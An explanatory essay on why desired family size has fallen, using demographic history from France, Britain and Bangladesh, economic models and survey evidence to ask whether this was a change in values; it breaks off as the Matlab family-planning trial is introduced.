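# Falling desired family size as a test case for values that change with the conditions they help create

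## What changed, how wants are measured, and when a change in wants is a change in values

Desired family size is the number of children people want to have. Two centuries ago, women in most countries with usable records bore five or more children. The world average today is a little over two, and in the poorer countries where interviewers have asked repeatedly, the number of children women say they want has fallen along with the number they have. Nobody planned the whole change, but many of the conditions behind it came from things earlier generations valued. They wanted their children to live, built schools and let girls into them, and opened jobs to women. People who grew up under those conditions then wanted smaller families than their grandparents had.

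The fall may therefore be a case of endogenous value change, in which people come to value different things because of conditions that their own or their predecessors' values helped to produce. Whether it is one matters to anyone who acts on other people's behalf for decades, such as a government with a long-term plan or an AI system whose reward function (the numerical rule by which it scores outcomes) is based on what people want today. But a couple may have the same values as their great-grandparents and want two children instead of six only because children now cost more and almost all of them survive.

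### The demographic transition

The demographic transition is the historical shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first and births follow some decades later, so the population grows fast in between. Sweden, which has compiled national figures on births and deaths since 1749, followed this pattern. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, dates the start of the Swedish fall in deaths to around 1800, when 270 of every 1,000 infants died before their first birthday. By 1900 the figure was 107, and by 2000 it was 3. Births fell much later. The total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if a given year's birth rates applied at every age) stayed near 4.5 until about 1880. It fell by 1.7 children between 1900 and 1950 and by another 0.7 between 1950 and 2000.

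Other countries departed from this pattern. In France, births fell many decades before deaths did. Most populations outside Europe began their transitions at six or more children per woman, while Sweden started lower because Western Europeans married late and many never married.

Later declines in birth rates were also faster. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, modelled each country's birth rate as a plateau, a straight decline and a lower plateau. They dated the British decline from 1884 to 1939, the Danish from 1886 to 1983 and the Brazilian from 1956 to 2010. Ethiopia's began in 1994 and is still going on. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, going from more than six children per woman to fewer than three took 95 years in the United Kingdom, 11 in China (before the one-child policy) and 10 in Iran. Ten years is too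 short for daughters to replace their mothers, so much of Iran's fall must have come from women who began limiting births partway through their childbearing years.

Iran's fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1985 to 1.7 in 2022. South Korea's was about 6 in the 1950s, according to Our World in Data's *Fertility Rate*, and had fallen to 0.72 by 2023. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate fell from 3.65 in 1960 to 1.57 in 2025. Sub-Saharan Africa is the large exception, at 4.3, though its rate has dropped by a third since 1980.

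The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the global fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1 where few children die, but Fernández-Villaverde and Guner think 2.2 is more accurate for the whole world. The global rate was therefore already close to replacement, and in *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) judge that by 2026 it had probably dropped below that level for the first time. They also find that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, a pattern they think none of the usual explanations can account for.

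### Asking people how many children they want

To find out how many children people want, someone has to ask them, and hardly anyone did so systematically before the 1930s. Birth registers show how many children nineteenth-century Swedes had, but researchers can only infer how many they wanted.

The oldest survey measure is ideal family size, the number of children a respondent names as best. In 1936 the Gallup poll asked Americans how many children would be ideal for the average American family. The sociologists Norman Ryder and Charles Westoff later called the question nearly meaningless because each respondent has to imagine an average family for herself. European pollsters now ask it in two forms, one about families in general and one about the respondent herself. The general form mostly measures the norm, the shared expectation about family size. The personal form comes closer to what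 the woman would choose, though nobody can be sure what income or husband she has in mind when she answers.

A fertility intention is a person's plan for how many children to have, or for whether to have one within a set time. Because the plan already accounts for circumstances such as her rent and her job, it predicts births better than an ideal does but is weaker evidence of her values. Wanted fertility is the fertility rate calculated by counting only the births that women say they wanted.

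All of these numbers have faults. One that bears directly on value change is that women tend to adjust their answers to the number of children they already have. A mother of five who once hoped for three will hesitate to tell a stranger that two of her children were too many. Vogl notes that this biases the usual measures toward counting births as wanted. It also means that when births fall for any reason, stated ideals will fall afterward, and an analyst can mistake this for a change in what women want. To correct for the bias, John Casterline and Laila El-Zeini proposed in 2007 to record what women want at one survey, then count the births that exceed those wishes by the next. Their method found somewhat more unwanted births than the standard one, but still showed a close match between what women wanted and what they had.

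Other respondents give no number and say that it is up to God, or that one takes what comes. Analysts who drop these answers lose the people for whom family size is not yet a matter of choice, and a shrinking share of such answers may be the earliest sign of change. Respondents may also say "two" out of politeness if the interviewer seems to come from a ministry that promotes small families.

The same woman may give a different answer when asked again. In *Stability and change in personal fertility ideals among US women in heterosexual relationships*, Ray, Harcey and colleagues (2018) followed 879 American women who were 25 to 45 years old at the first interview and had the same partner at the second, about three years later. Interviewers asked each woman exactly how many children she would choose to have in her whole life, regardless of how many she had or expected to have. Sixty-nine percent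 gave the same number both times and 31 percent changed it. About half of those who changed went up and half went down, mostly by one child, so the average barely changed, from 2.59 to 2.60.

Women who first said three or more were far more likely to lower their number than women who first said two, and those who first said none or one were far more likely to raise it. This may reflect a two-child norm, but random noise in the answers would produce the same pattern, since an unusually high or low answer is likely to be followed by a more typical one. Two interviews are not enough to separate the explanations. Women who had a baby between the interviews were much less likely to lower their ideal, which fits the worry that mothers adjust their answers. The sample is also limited, because only 37 percent of the people approached completed the first survey, and the women who did were better educated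 than average.

Ray and colleagues also discuss a more radical view, from the demographers Máire Ní Bhrolcháin and Éva Beaujouan, that people have no stored preference about family size and form one when asked, based on their present circumstances and the ideas around them. If that is right, a survey measures the setting more than the person. But in the American results, individual answers shift by about one child and the shifts cancel out, so they would not explain a drop of three or four children in a whole country's average.

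### Constraint, norm and taste

If a population's stated wants really have fallen, its constraints, norms or tastes could have changed. A constraint is a price, income, law or lack of knowledge that limits choice without changing tastes. A norm is a shared expectation about family size that makes it harder to choose a different size. A taste is what a person would choose with constraints and norms held fixed.

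In 1973 the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that couples will limit births within marriage only when three conditions hold. Fertility must fall within "the calculus of conscious choice", fewer births must seem to bring some advantage, and couples must have the means to prevent them. Later demographers shortened this to "ready, willing and able". Couples are ready when a smaller family seems advantageous, willing when limiting births is thinkable and respectable, and able when they have a workable method. Readiness and ability are largely matters of constraint. Norms and tastes affect willingness, though tastes also affect what counts as an advantage. According to Vogl, economists have mostly taken conscious choice for granted and focused on advantage, while social demographers have insisted on all three conditions.

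The economists' approach goes back to Becker (1960), in *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*. Incomes had risen for a century while births fell, and many observers thought people's taste for children was waning. Becker proposed to treat children as economists treat cars or houses, as durable goods that give satisfaction, cost money and sometimes earn it. He argued that just as richer families buy better cars but seldom many more of them, parents with more money mainly spend more on each child, on schools, music lessons or a separate bedroom. He called this higher "quality", and added that he did not mean morally better.

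The 1960 paper had a gap. Becker thought that higher income should still raise the number of children slightly, and he had to lean on poor families' ignorance of contraception to explain why they had more. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, closed it with a point about household budgets. If *n* is the number of children, *q* the quality of each, *p* the price of a unit of quality, *c* everything else the family buys and *I* its income, then

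*pnq* + *c* = *I*.

One more child costs *pq*, so anything that leads parents to spend more on each child makes every additional child more expensive. Parents may therefore have fewer children as their income rises, even though they would like to have more children and spend more on each. Doepke (2014), in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children*, points out that the evidence for this trade-off is uneven. Researchers who used twin births as unplanned additions to a family found that an extra child had little or no effect on children's education in Norway and Israel, where the state pays for school, but did have an effect in developing countries.

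Doepke says the account is economic because it assumes that preferences are given. George Stigler and Becker turned that assumption into a doctrine in 1977. They argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next, and should look for a changed price or income behind every change in behavior. Their best-known example is music. Someone who listens a great deal gets better at enjoying it, so each further hour yields more enjoyment. The price of enjoyment falls while her taste for it stays the same. By the same reasoning, a woman with ten years of schooling who wants two children when her mother wanted six could have the same tastes as her mother but different skills.

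But if every lasting change in a person counts as a skill, no observation could ever show a change in taste, and "tastes are stable" becomes a rule for conducting research, perhaps a good one, rather than a finding about people. By the definition of taste above, if schooling leaves a woman wanting fewer children than an unschooled woman would want in the same circumstances, with the same prices and neighbors, then her taste differs, whatever Stigler and Becker would have called it. Some economists allowed for such differences. Easterlin, Pollak and Wachter (1980), in *Toward a More General Economic Model of Fertility Determination*, built a model with endogenous preferences, which form inside the model rather than being taken as given.

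Becker held that social pressure cannot change what children cost and affects only the family's preferences, which groups norms with tastes. It is useful to separate the two because a norm depends on other people. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) distinguishes models that take the expected family size as given from models in which it arises from what everyone else does. In the second kind, a couple who stop at one child make having one child slightly more normal for their friends. Family size can then keep falling for a while with no further change in prices and no change in anyone's private tastes.

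There is good evidence that both constraints and ideals affect how many children people have. The economist T. Paul Schultz showed that when the world price of butter rose in the nineteenth century, Swedish women, who did most of the dairy work, earned more and had fewer children. It is hard to see how the price of butter could have changed anyone's ideals directly. Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied American women whose parents had immigrated. These women had about 0.2 more children for each additional child in the 1950 fertility rate of their father's country of birth, although they all faced American prices, wages and laws. Something other than those constraints had come with the family, though it was not necessarily ideals, since immigrant families also differ in money and education.

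Evidence from whole countries is harder to interpret. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that income alone does little to predict when a country's births begin to fall. The decline is more likely to start once it has started in countries that are close in both geography and language; closeness in only one makes no clear difference. This pattern may reflect the spread of ideas, but knowledge of contraception spreads along the same paths, and gaining that knowledge removes a constraint without necessarily changing what people want. Vogl describes an emerging consensus that economic change altered the best number of children for a family to have, while culture determined when and where people acted on it. This is a reasonable account of births, but it leaves open whether the people who acted came to value something new.

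### From six children to two with the same tastes

An example with invented numbers shows how much constraints alone can explain. A couple has tastes that never change. They spend a third of their income on children, and they use that money to make the children's combined adult earning power as large as possible. In symbols, they maximize ⅔ ln *c* + ⅓ ln(*nw*), where *c* is their own consumption, *n* is the number of surviving children and *w* is what each child will earn as an adult.

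At the start the couple have an income of 90 and spend 30 of it on children. A child without schooling costs 7.5, after subtracting the value of its farm work, and will earn 10. A schooled child costs 30 and will earn 20. The couple prefer four unschooled children to one schooled child because the four will earn 40 in total. Since a third of infants die, they want six births to end up with four children. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that infants who die cost nothing.

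Clean water and vaccines then end the infant deaths, and nothing else changes. The couple still want four surviving children, which now takes four births.

Later a town grows up nearby. The couple's income doubles to 180, which leaves 60 for children. An unschooled child will still earn 10 but now costs 15, because the mother could earn wages in the hours she spends on the child and there is less farm work for the child to do. A schooled child still costs 30, since the state has begun to pay the teachers, but will now earn 40. With 60, the couple could have four unschooled children, who would earn 40 in total, or two schooled children, who would earn 80, so they want two.

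| Stage | Income | Spent on children | Best choice | Surviving children wanted | Births wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High infant deaths, farm economy | 90 | 30 | No school | 4 | 6 |
| No infant deaths, farm economy | 90 | 30 | No school | 4 | 4 |
| No infant deaths, town economy | 180 | 60 | School | 2 | 2 |

An interviewer who asked the couple at each stage how many births they wanted would record six, then four, then two, and might report a collapse in the desire for children. But the couple would say six again if the old prices and death rate came back.

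The middle row matches what researchers have found. Becker had argued that parents care about how many children survive, not how many are born, so fewer deaths should lead to correspondingly fewer births. Philipp Ager and colleagues tested this idea on the arrival of the smallpox vaccine in Sweden, and Vogl reports that women there had fewer births but no fewer surviving children. Better survival can therefore explain a drop from six births to four in a case like this one, but the drop from four surviving children to two needs another cause.

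### How one generation's values reach the next

Child survival nonetheless shows the influence of earlier values most clearly. Swedish life expectancy began to climb faster in the late nineteenth century, when Western governments were filtering water, draining swamps and vaccinating children. They did so because people wanted children to live, and smaller families could follow without anyone wanting them. In the worked example, better child survival changes only constraints, but it may also change norms. The demographer Samuel Preston suggested in 1978 that communities which lose many children develop practices that keep births high, even among parents who have lost none. These practices lose their purpose once the deaths stop, and if they lapse, girls who grow up afterward learn that having fewer children is normal.

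Girls' schooling can work through all three channels at once. A schooled woman can earn more, so she gives up more income when she spends time with children. She is also more likely to know about contraception. Those are both constraints, but she also reads, argues and meets people outside her family. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted by Our World in Data, credits the low birth rate of the Indian state of Kerala to public discussion among literate women and men, and describes the result as the emergence of new values.

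There is fairly strong evidence that schooling lowers births. In Nigeria, Una Osili and Bridget Long used the introduction of free universal primary education to estimate that one more year of school cut a woman's early births by 0.26. In western Kenya, Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer found that subsidies for schooling reduced teenage pregnancy. But these studies counted births and pregnancies, and a girl who stays in school until sixteen may only be having her children later. These counts also don't show whether schooling gave women the new values Sen describes or raised the earnings they would give up to care for children.

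Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found that in nineteenth-century Prussia, education lowered fertility and lower fertility also raised education, since parents with fewer children could do more for each. A generation that values schooling thus has smaller families, and its children get more schooling and have smaller families still. This feedback can occur through constraints alone, but it can also involve a change in norms or tastes.

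### Three tests

Three questions help to tell a change in values from its look-alikes in any particular case:

1. Did wants move, and not only births?
2. Did the change outlast the condition that started it?
3. Did earlier values produce that condition?

Births can fall without a change in how many children people want, for example when a family planning clinic opens or couples marry later. The best evidence that wants changed is a preference recorded before the births in question, because ideals stated afterward shift toward the number of children a woman already has. Where no surveys exist, historians have to infer wants from the timing of the decline and from who changed first, which makes any conclusion about wants weaker.

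The best way to tell a change in constraints from other kinds of change is to see whether it outlasts its cause. This is also the hardest test to observe, because child mortality and illiteracy rarely come back. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 came close to such a return. Jenna Nobles and colleagues found that birth rates afterward rose in the Indonesian communities that had lost people, and that deaths elsewhere in the community mattered as well as deaths in the family. Those parents had kept their old aims and acted on them when circumstances changed back. Migrants offer another test, because they leave the original condition behind and may or may not keep the wants they had there. But persistence alone doesn't show that values have changed. People still know how to use contraception after a campaign ends, and lasting knowledge can look a lot like a lasting taste. A norm may also survive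 for a generation and then fade, so the length of the observation period matters.

A change in wants is endogenous when earlier values helped bring it about. When the boll weevil, a beetle, ruined cotton harvests in the American South, families left farming and had fewer children, but no one's values had caused the infestation. In Nigeria, people built schools because of values they already held, so any resulting change in wants is endogenous, even though the builders had literacy in mind and not family size. A lasting change in wants that began with a pest or a distant price would still be a change in values, but not an endogenous one.

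## France and Britain: births fell when beliefs about family size changed

In most countries where births have fallen, child deaths, schooling, wages and ideas about family size all changed within a few decades of each other, so it is hard to tell which of them contributed to the fall. France and Britain give clearer evidence. French couples began to have fewer children in the eighteenth century, when the country had little schooling and even less industry. British couples began in the late 1870s, so abruptly that gradual changes such as rising wages cannot explain the timing. No survey recorded how many children couples wanted in either case.

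### France before schools and factories

The date of the French decline was uncertain until recently. France took its first modern census in 1851, and for earlier periods demographers had to reconstruct families from the parish registers of a few dozen small villages. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) used family trees posted on the genealogy website geni.com. Most such trees leave out the brothers and sisters of direct ancestors, which makes past families look smaller than they were. Blanc therefore kept only people for whom at least one parent in the four preceding generations had more than one recorded child. That left 31,553 people out of some 370,000 with a tie to France. The family trees agree closely with the censuses for the years when both exist.

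In these family trees, the French decline starts around 1760. The average fell from about 4.5 children to 3.5 in roughly forty years, while English women were still having almost six.

The usual economic causes of falling births were missing in France. About half of French children died before the age of five, as elsewhere in Europe, so parents were not responding to better child survival. In 1750, French literacy was half the English level, and French income per head took another century to reach the level England already had. Couples had no new method of contraception either. They relied mainly on withdrawal, which the Bible mentions. Knowledge of it may still have spread, since Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained in 1778 that "fatal secrets" for cheating nature had reached even the villages.

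Blanc attributes the fall in births to the Catholic Church's loss of influence over people. The Church considered withdrawal a sin, and after the Council of Trent in the sixteenth century its clergy taught more insistently that the purpose of marriage was to have children. The best record of the change is a set of wills from Provence collected by the historian Michel Vovelle. Only 13 percent of them opened in secular language in the 1690s, compared with more than 80 percent on the eve of the Revolution. By then people had also largely stopped leaving money for perpetual masses for their souls.

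France's revolutionary government required all priests to swear loyalty to the new secular state. To compare regions across the country, Blanc uses the share of clergy in each district who were "refractory" in 1791, meaning that they had refused the oath. Blanc takes a high share as a sign that the local population was still devout. The measure seems reasonable, because places where many priests refused also had high church attendance at Easter in 1966.

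Across 85 *départements*, the French administrative regions, births fell about ten years later for every ten more priests per hundred who refused. The estimate hardly changed when Blanc controlled for the number of clergy and abbeys, literacy, population density and desertion from the army. On their own, literacy, density and urbanization each had no clear relation to when births fell. Among people in the family trees after 1760, those born where every priest refused had about one more child than those born where none did, a difference roughly equal to the national decline up to 1800.

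Regions that lost their faith might always have differed from the rest, and Blanc has two good checks on this. First, the districts where priests would later refuse the oath did not have reliably larger families before 1760, and the gap appeared only afterward. Second, Blanc studied 1,438 people whose parents had moved, comparing people who were born in the same district, and so shared local laws, prices and land, but whose parents came from different districts. Those whose parents came from places where every priest refused had about 0.75 more children than those whose parents came from places where none did. The parents had therefore brought something with them that affected family size, though it was not necessarily belief.

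It is harder to establish that secularization caused the fall in births. The oath came thirty years after births began to fall, and couples who practiced withdrawal had a reason to avoid confession, so smaller families may have weakened the Church as well as resulted from its weakening. The wills are some evidence that secularization came first, because secular language was already spreading in Provence after the 1730s, but they cover only one region. Blanc (2026), in a newer version under the same title, still holds that secularization "accounts for" the early decline. That is a little stronger than the evidence on direction allows, though no rival explanation fits the dates as well. The Revolution's changes to inheritance law, for instance, probably helped to keep births falling but came too late to start the fall.

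### How small families spread from France

The first large attempt to explain the rest of Europe was the Princeton European Fertility Project, which Ansley Coale, the author of the "ready, willing and able" conditions, led in the 1960s and 1970s. Its researchers gathered birth figures for hundreds of provinces and compared them with those of the Hutterites, a North American religious group whose members have very large families and do not limit births. Their index of fertility within marriage was

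*I* = *B* / (*M*₁*G*₁ + *M*₂*G*₂ + …),

where *B* is the number of births to married women in a year, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are the numbers of married women in each age group, and *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on are the Hutterite birth rates at those ages. An index of 0.7 means that wives had 70 percent of the births they would have had at Hutterite rates. The Princeton researchers dated the start of a province's decline to the point at which the index had fallen by a tenth.

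Language predicted when births began to fall better than wealth did. In Belgium, Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with nearby Dutch-speaking ones with similar economies. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the pairs, and on average twenty years earlier. In 1880 literacy was 59 percent in French-speaking Liège and 61 percent in Dutch-speaking Bruges, yet the decline began in 1875 in Liège and in 1905 in Bruges. The gap was even wider in Spain. The decline began in 1865 in Barcelona, where people spoke Catalan, a relative of French, and in 1925 in Bilbao, in the Basque Country, where literacy was slightly higher. According to the project's summary statements, economic and social change had played little part in the decline, and a new idea had spread among people who could talk to one another.

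Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021), in *Fertility and Modernity*, matched 775 regions in 25 countries with the language or dialect that people spoke there in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They then counted how many branches of the language family tree separated each one from Parisian French, on a scale from 0 to 10, with Italian at 6. Within the same country, each step away from French delayed the fall in births by about 2.2 years, or 22 years over the full scale. Distance from English mattered less, and not at all once they allowed for literacy, density, urbanization and nearness to coal. If small families had been a by-product of the Industrial Revolution, distance from English should have been the better predictor.

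The effect of distance from French was strongest around 1890 and had vanished by the 1940s, when the most distant regions had caught up. We would expect this pattern if language slowed the arrival of something new, but not if peoples differed permanently in how much they liked children, because the gap would then have remained.

Later critics have weakened the Princeton project's claim about the economy more than its claim about language. Guinnane, Okun and Trussell (1994), in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, showed that the project's index can miss the first stages of a decline and so cannot support strong statements about when declines began. Brown and Guinnane (2003), in *Two Statistical Problems in the Princeton Project on the European Fertility Transition*, found that its provinces were too big, averaging more than 900,000 people in Prussia, and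 that figures for such large areas blur the local differences needed to detect an economic effect. They also found that many of the tests compared provinces at a single date, although Coale's theory was about change over time. Studies of Germany that used much smaller districts, 407 in Prussia and 138 in rural Bavaria, did find that economic conditions mattered.

Brown and Guinnane could demonstrate the problem only for Germany, and in the 2007 version, *Regions and time in the European fertility transition*, they asked for "cautious re-thinking" of the project's conclusions. Their criticism applies less to the Belgian result because it is based on pairs of villages. It applies more to Spolaore and Wacziarg, who took their dates from the Princeton maps, but their argument doesn't depend on the economy being unimportant. In their data, regions with more schooling, more town dwellers and fewer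 infant deaths had lower birth rates, and language affected when the decline began.

Their model explains how both can be true. A couple chooses a number of births *f*, up to the maximum *F* that they would have if they did nothing to prevent them. Their satisfaction is

*bf* − (*c*/2)*f*² − *s*(*F* − *f*),

where *b* measures the benefit of children, *c* their cost, and *s* the penalty for each birth the couple prevents. The penalty may be shame, sin or gossip, or simply the difficulty of finding out how to prevent a birth. The best choice is (*b* + *s*)/*c* births, or *F* if that is smaller.

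Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 7, *c* is 1 and the penalty *s* is 5. When *b* is 5, the couple has seven births, but would have five without the penalty. Farm work for children then disappears, and *b* falls to 3. Without the penalty they would now have three births, but 3 + 5 is still more than 7, so they still have seven. If the penalty drops to 1 years later, they have four. Someone looking for an economic cause in the year births fell would find none, although the earlier economic change had made most of the fall possible.

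In this example the couple's tastes never change. The economic shift alters a constraint, and the later drop in the penalty alters a norm if the penalty came from shame, or another constraint if it came from ignorance. Spolaore and Wacziarg do not try to separate shame from ignorance, though they think both attitudes and information spread.

### The trial of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant

The birth rate in England and Wales barely declined before the late 1870s, then fell sharply in every region, in both towns and the countryside. Beach and Hanlon (2021) argue in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* that the most plausible trigger was a court case about a pamphlet.

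The pamphlet was *The Fruits of Philosophy*, which the American doctor Charles Knowlton had written in 1832. It argued that married couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families and described crude methods of doing so. English booksellers had sold small numbers of it since 1834 without trouble. Then a Bristol bookseller allegedly added obscene pictures to an edition of 1875–76, and the authorities prosecuted him and the publisher, Charles Watts.

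Watts was a friend of Charles Bradlaugh, a well-known campaigner against religious privilege. Bradlaugh and a fellow activist, Annie Besant, saw a chance both to test the censorship law and to publicize family planning. They printed a new edition and told the police when and where they would sell it. Some 20,000 people reportedly gathered for the first hearing in London in April 1877. At the five-day main trial in June, the defendants argued that smaller families would relieve poverty. The Solicitor-General replied that preventing conception was "contrary both to the law of God and the law of man".

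The jury convicted Bradlaugh and Besant, and the court sentenced each to six months in prison and a £200 fine. A higher court reversed the verdict on a technicality in 1878, but by then the case had drawn wide attention to family planning. British newspapers had printed almost nothing on the subject before 1877. Beach and Hanlon counted nearly 1,200 articles from that year that named Bradlaugh or Besant, and just under 300 that used the phrase "Population Question", the Victorian term for the debate over family planning. One provincial paper complained that other journalists had spread this "moral ordure" on the breakfast tables of thousands of families.

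The newspapers argued about whether limiting a family was right but did not explain how to do it. Pamphlets with instructions sold well, and Besant's own, *The Law of Population*, had sold 175,000 copies by 1891. But the methods were old, and some of the advice was wrong, including Besant's account of the safest days in the month.

### British families abroad and new newspapers at home

Much else was changing in Britain when births fell after the famous trial, so the timing of the fall alone is weak evidence that the trial caused it. Beach and Hanlon first compared people of British descent living in other economies with their neighbors of other descent.

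Beach and Hanlon had the most data for Canada. They compared counties by the share of residents of British origin and estimated births from the ages of children in the census. Relative to a county of entirely French origin, a county of entirely British origin had 12 to 13 percent fewer births after 1877 than its earlier rate would predict. The two kinds of county had not been diverging before then. Beach and Hanlon also compared women within the same county, allowing for age and the household's occupation. British-origin women had about 5 fewer births a year per 1,000 women than the earlier pattern implied, a drop of 4 percent. This drop is smaller partly because the census data on individuals miss children who lived apart from their mothers. Some French Canadians may also have copied their English-speaking neighbors, which would narrow the gap within a county.

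French Canadians are a useful comparison group. Most of their ancestors had left France in the seventeenth century, before births fell there, and French Canadians had continued to have large families. Beach and Hanlon found no report of the trial in Quebec's French-language newspapers in the late 1870s. The same papers covered Bradlaugh at length after 1880, when he quarreled with Parliament over a religious oath, so the language difference alone does not explain why they didn't report the trial.

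In the United States, Beach and Hanlon compared married women whose parents had both come from Britain with those whose parents had come from elsewhere in Europe. In South Africa's Cape Colony, they compared districts with more British settlers to districts with more Afrikaners, the descendants of Dutch settlers. Births fell more among the British in both countries, although the South African result depends somewhat on how much weight the larger districts receive.

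These comparisons make an economic or legal cause unlikely, because a farmer's wife in Canada, a dockworker's wife in Liverpool and a settler's wife in Cape Town faced different wages and laws. But the comparisons show only that something happened among people with ties to Britain around 1877, not that the trial was the cause.

Beach and Hanlon compared 98 districts in England and Wales, all outside London, that had gained a local newspaper within three years before or after the end of 1877. Whether a paper opened in 1876 or 1879 was largely a matter of chance, but only the earlier one could report the trial as it happened. In a large sample of surviving papers, a district that gained a paper before the trial had about ten more articles on the case. Annual births per 1,000 women fell by 4.5 more in these districts than in the others, or by 2.7 more after allowing for marriage patterns, mortality,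 industry and earlier birth rates.

| Comparison | Extra fall in yearly births per 1,000 women after 1877 |
|---|---|
| Canadian counties, all British origin against all French origin | 16 to 18 |
| Canadian women in the same county, British origin against others | 5 |
| Married American women, British parents against other European parents | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| English and Welsh districts, new newspaper just before the trial against just after | 2.7 to 4.5 |

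The newspaper design has two weaknesses. Ninety-eight districts is a small number, and those that gained a paper before the trial already had more newspapers than the others, a difference Beach and Hanlon could adjust for but not remove. Their best defense is a test in which they repeated the analysis as if the trial had taken place in each year from 1872 to 1882. A new paper made a clear difference to births only around 1877 and 1878, which suggests that coverage of the trial lowered births, rather than new papers in general.

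Couples reacted partly by marrying later. Marriages fell by about 2 percent where the extra newspaper had opened. Beach and Hanlon calculate that the drop in marriages explains at most 30 to 40 percent of the fall in births, so most of the fall came from couples who had fewer children without delaying marriage.

### A new wish or an old one

Beach and Hanlon suggest that rising returns to education and similar changes had already given British couples strong reasons to have smaller families, but that a rigid Victorian norm held them back until the trial made the subject respectable. They concede that some other event might have done the same soon afterward. On this account, couples before the trial were in the same situation as those in the invented example above, where births stay at seven while the number a couple would freely choose drops to three.

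Most of the women who had fewer children in 1879 were already adults in 1876, so the court case could not have changed how they were raised. Because the change took only two years and happened on three continents, it seems more likely that these women learned that other decent people approved of something they already wanted than that they came to like children less.

But people can also change their minds quickly when someone gives them a reason. Besant and Bradlaugh told working families that too many children kept them poor. A reader who came to believe this would want fewer children than before, even if her tastes stayed the same.

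A charity lottery in London's docklands provides evidence on whether couples deliberately controlled their fertility before the trial. The brewer Henry Raine had founded a school for poor children there, and from 1758 to 1872 his trustees ran a lottery for its former girl pupils. Twice a year, up to six unmarried women aged 22 or older drew tickets, and the winner received £100 if she married within six months. Henderson (2025), in *Endogenous fertility in pre-transition England*, found that winners married earlier than losers but ended up with no more children, because they left longer gaps between births. Since the winners were picked by chance, they should not have differed from the losers in natural fertility. Henderson concludes that the winners were spacing their births on purpose, generations before Bradlaugh and Besant stood trial.

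The prize complicates this a little, because the school's girls typically earned £3 a year as servants, and £100 could have affected more about a marriage than when it took place. If Henderson is right, though, some ordinary English couples were already making conscious choices about births, and ignorance of how to limit births was not what kept families large. These couples could have had fewer children but didn't, either because they thought it wrong to limit births further, as Beach and Hanlon's reading implies, or because they had about as many children as they wanted. In the second case, the number of children people wanted had to change later.

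Henderson also reports some evidence against the trial as an explanation. In St. George in the East, the parish where the lottery took place, the crude birth rate showed no sign of falling until perhaps 1905, even though the parish was close to the courtroom. The figure is rough, because many of the parish's men were sailors and census takers may have missed them. Still, a poor dockside family probably had less to gain from having few children than a shopkeeper's family did. If so, hearing that limiting births was respectable would not have been enough to persuade such a family to do it.

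The French evidence contains a similar hint. Blanc found that in more densely populated places, the weakening of the Church was associated with a larger change in the timing of the decline in births. Blanc interprets this as a sign that the Church had kept families larger than parents wanted, and that parents in more developed places wanted fewer children. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Urbanization, another sign of development, shows no such pattern, and Blanc acknowledges that density may simply reflect overcrowding.

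A survey in 1876 might not have settled whether desired family size later changed. A Victorian wife who privately hoped to stop at three children could well have said that she would take what God sent. If she then answered "three" in 1880, only her willingness to state the wish would have changed.

### Whether belief led or followed

Neither country offers direct evidence on the first test, which is whether desired family size fell as well as births. Something other than prices plainly changed in both. In Britain it was most likely the norm, along with some new knowledge, and the number of children couples privately wanted had probably already been falling. In France the change took decades and passed from parents to children who grew up elsewhere, which makes a change in taste more plausible, but a norm handed down within families would look the same in the records.

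The British change clearly outlasted its trigger. Births kept falling after reports of the trial died down, which happened within a few years. By 1883–87 the gap between districts with and without the extra newspaper was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, but births had dropped in both groups, which suggests the other districts were catching up. Lasting knowledge of contraception could also explain the continued fall. France offers no similar test, because the Church never regained its old authority over the regions that had left it.

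In both countries, earlier values helped create the conditions for smaller families. Bradlaugh and Besant deliberately worked towards smaller families, which makes Britain unusual, since most people whose actions lowered births had other aims. They also depended on a large newspaper industry and widespread literacy, which people had built up for reasons unrelated to births. About 80 percent of brides and grooms were literate. The French case is more speculative. Some historians think the Church provoked its own decline by using its alliance with the monarchy to suppress Protestants and by refusing the sacraments to Jansenists, members of a strict Catholic movement, though Blanc regards the question as open. Provence and the Paris region had been among the most devout parts of France before they became the most secular. If these historians are right, the religious zeal of one generation helped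 produce small families that the zealous would have condemned.

In France, beliefs changed before material conditions did. The Church lost influence and births fell while many children still died and most people could not read. In Britain, beliefs seem to have changed only well after material conditions had. Industry and schooling had been giving British parents reasons to have fewer children for some time before 1877, but most still had large families. Such a delay can last for decades. German couples also had growing reasons to educate their children and have fewer of them, but births in Germany as a whole did not begin their main decline until after 1900.

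## Bangladesh and other poorer countries: how much of the fall was a change in wants

In the poorer countries where births fell after 1960, interviewers asked people how many children they wanted, which nobody had done in France or Britain before births fell there. In one district of Bangladesh, researchers also ran a trial. The records leave little doubt that desired family size fell along with births. Demographers still disagree about how much of the decline in births came from this change and how much from couples becoming able to act on wants they already had.

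### The Matlab trial

Matlab is a poor, isolated farming and fishing district. A research center chose it for cholera vaccine trials in the 1960s and has recorded births and deaths there since 1966. Those records made it a good place to test whether a health program alone could lower births in a poor society. In October 1977 the center began an unusually intensive family planning service in half of the area, which had a total population of about 200,000. Every two weeks, a married woman from the village visited each household with free pills, condoms and injections, and the program helped women who had side effects. The other half had a similar population and economy and kept the government's ordinary services.

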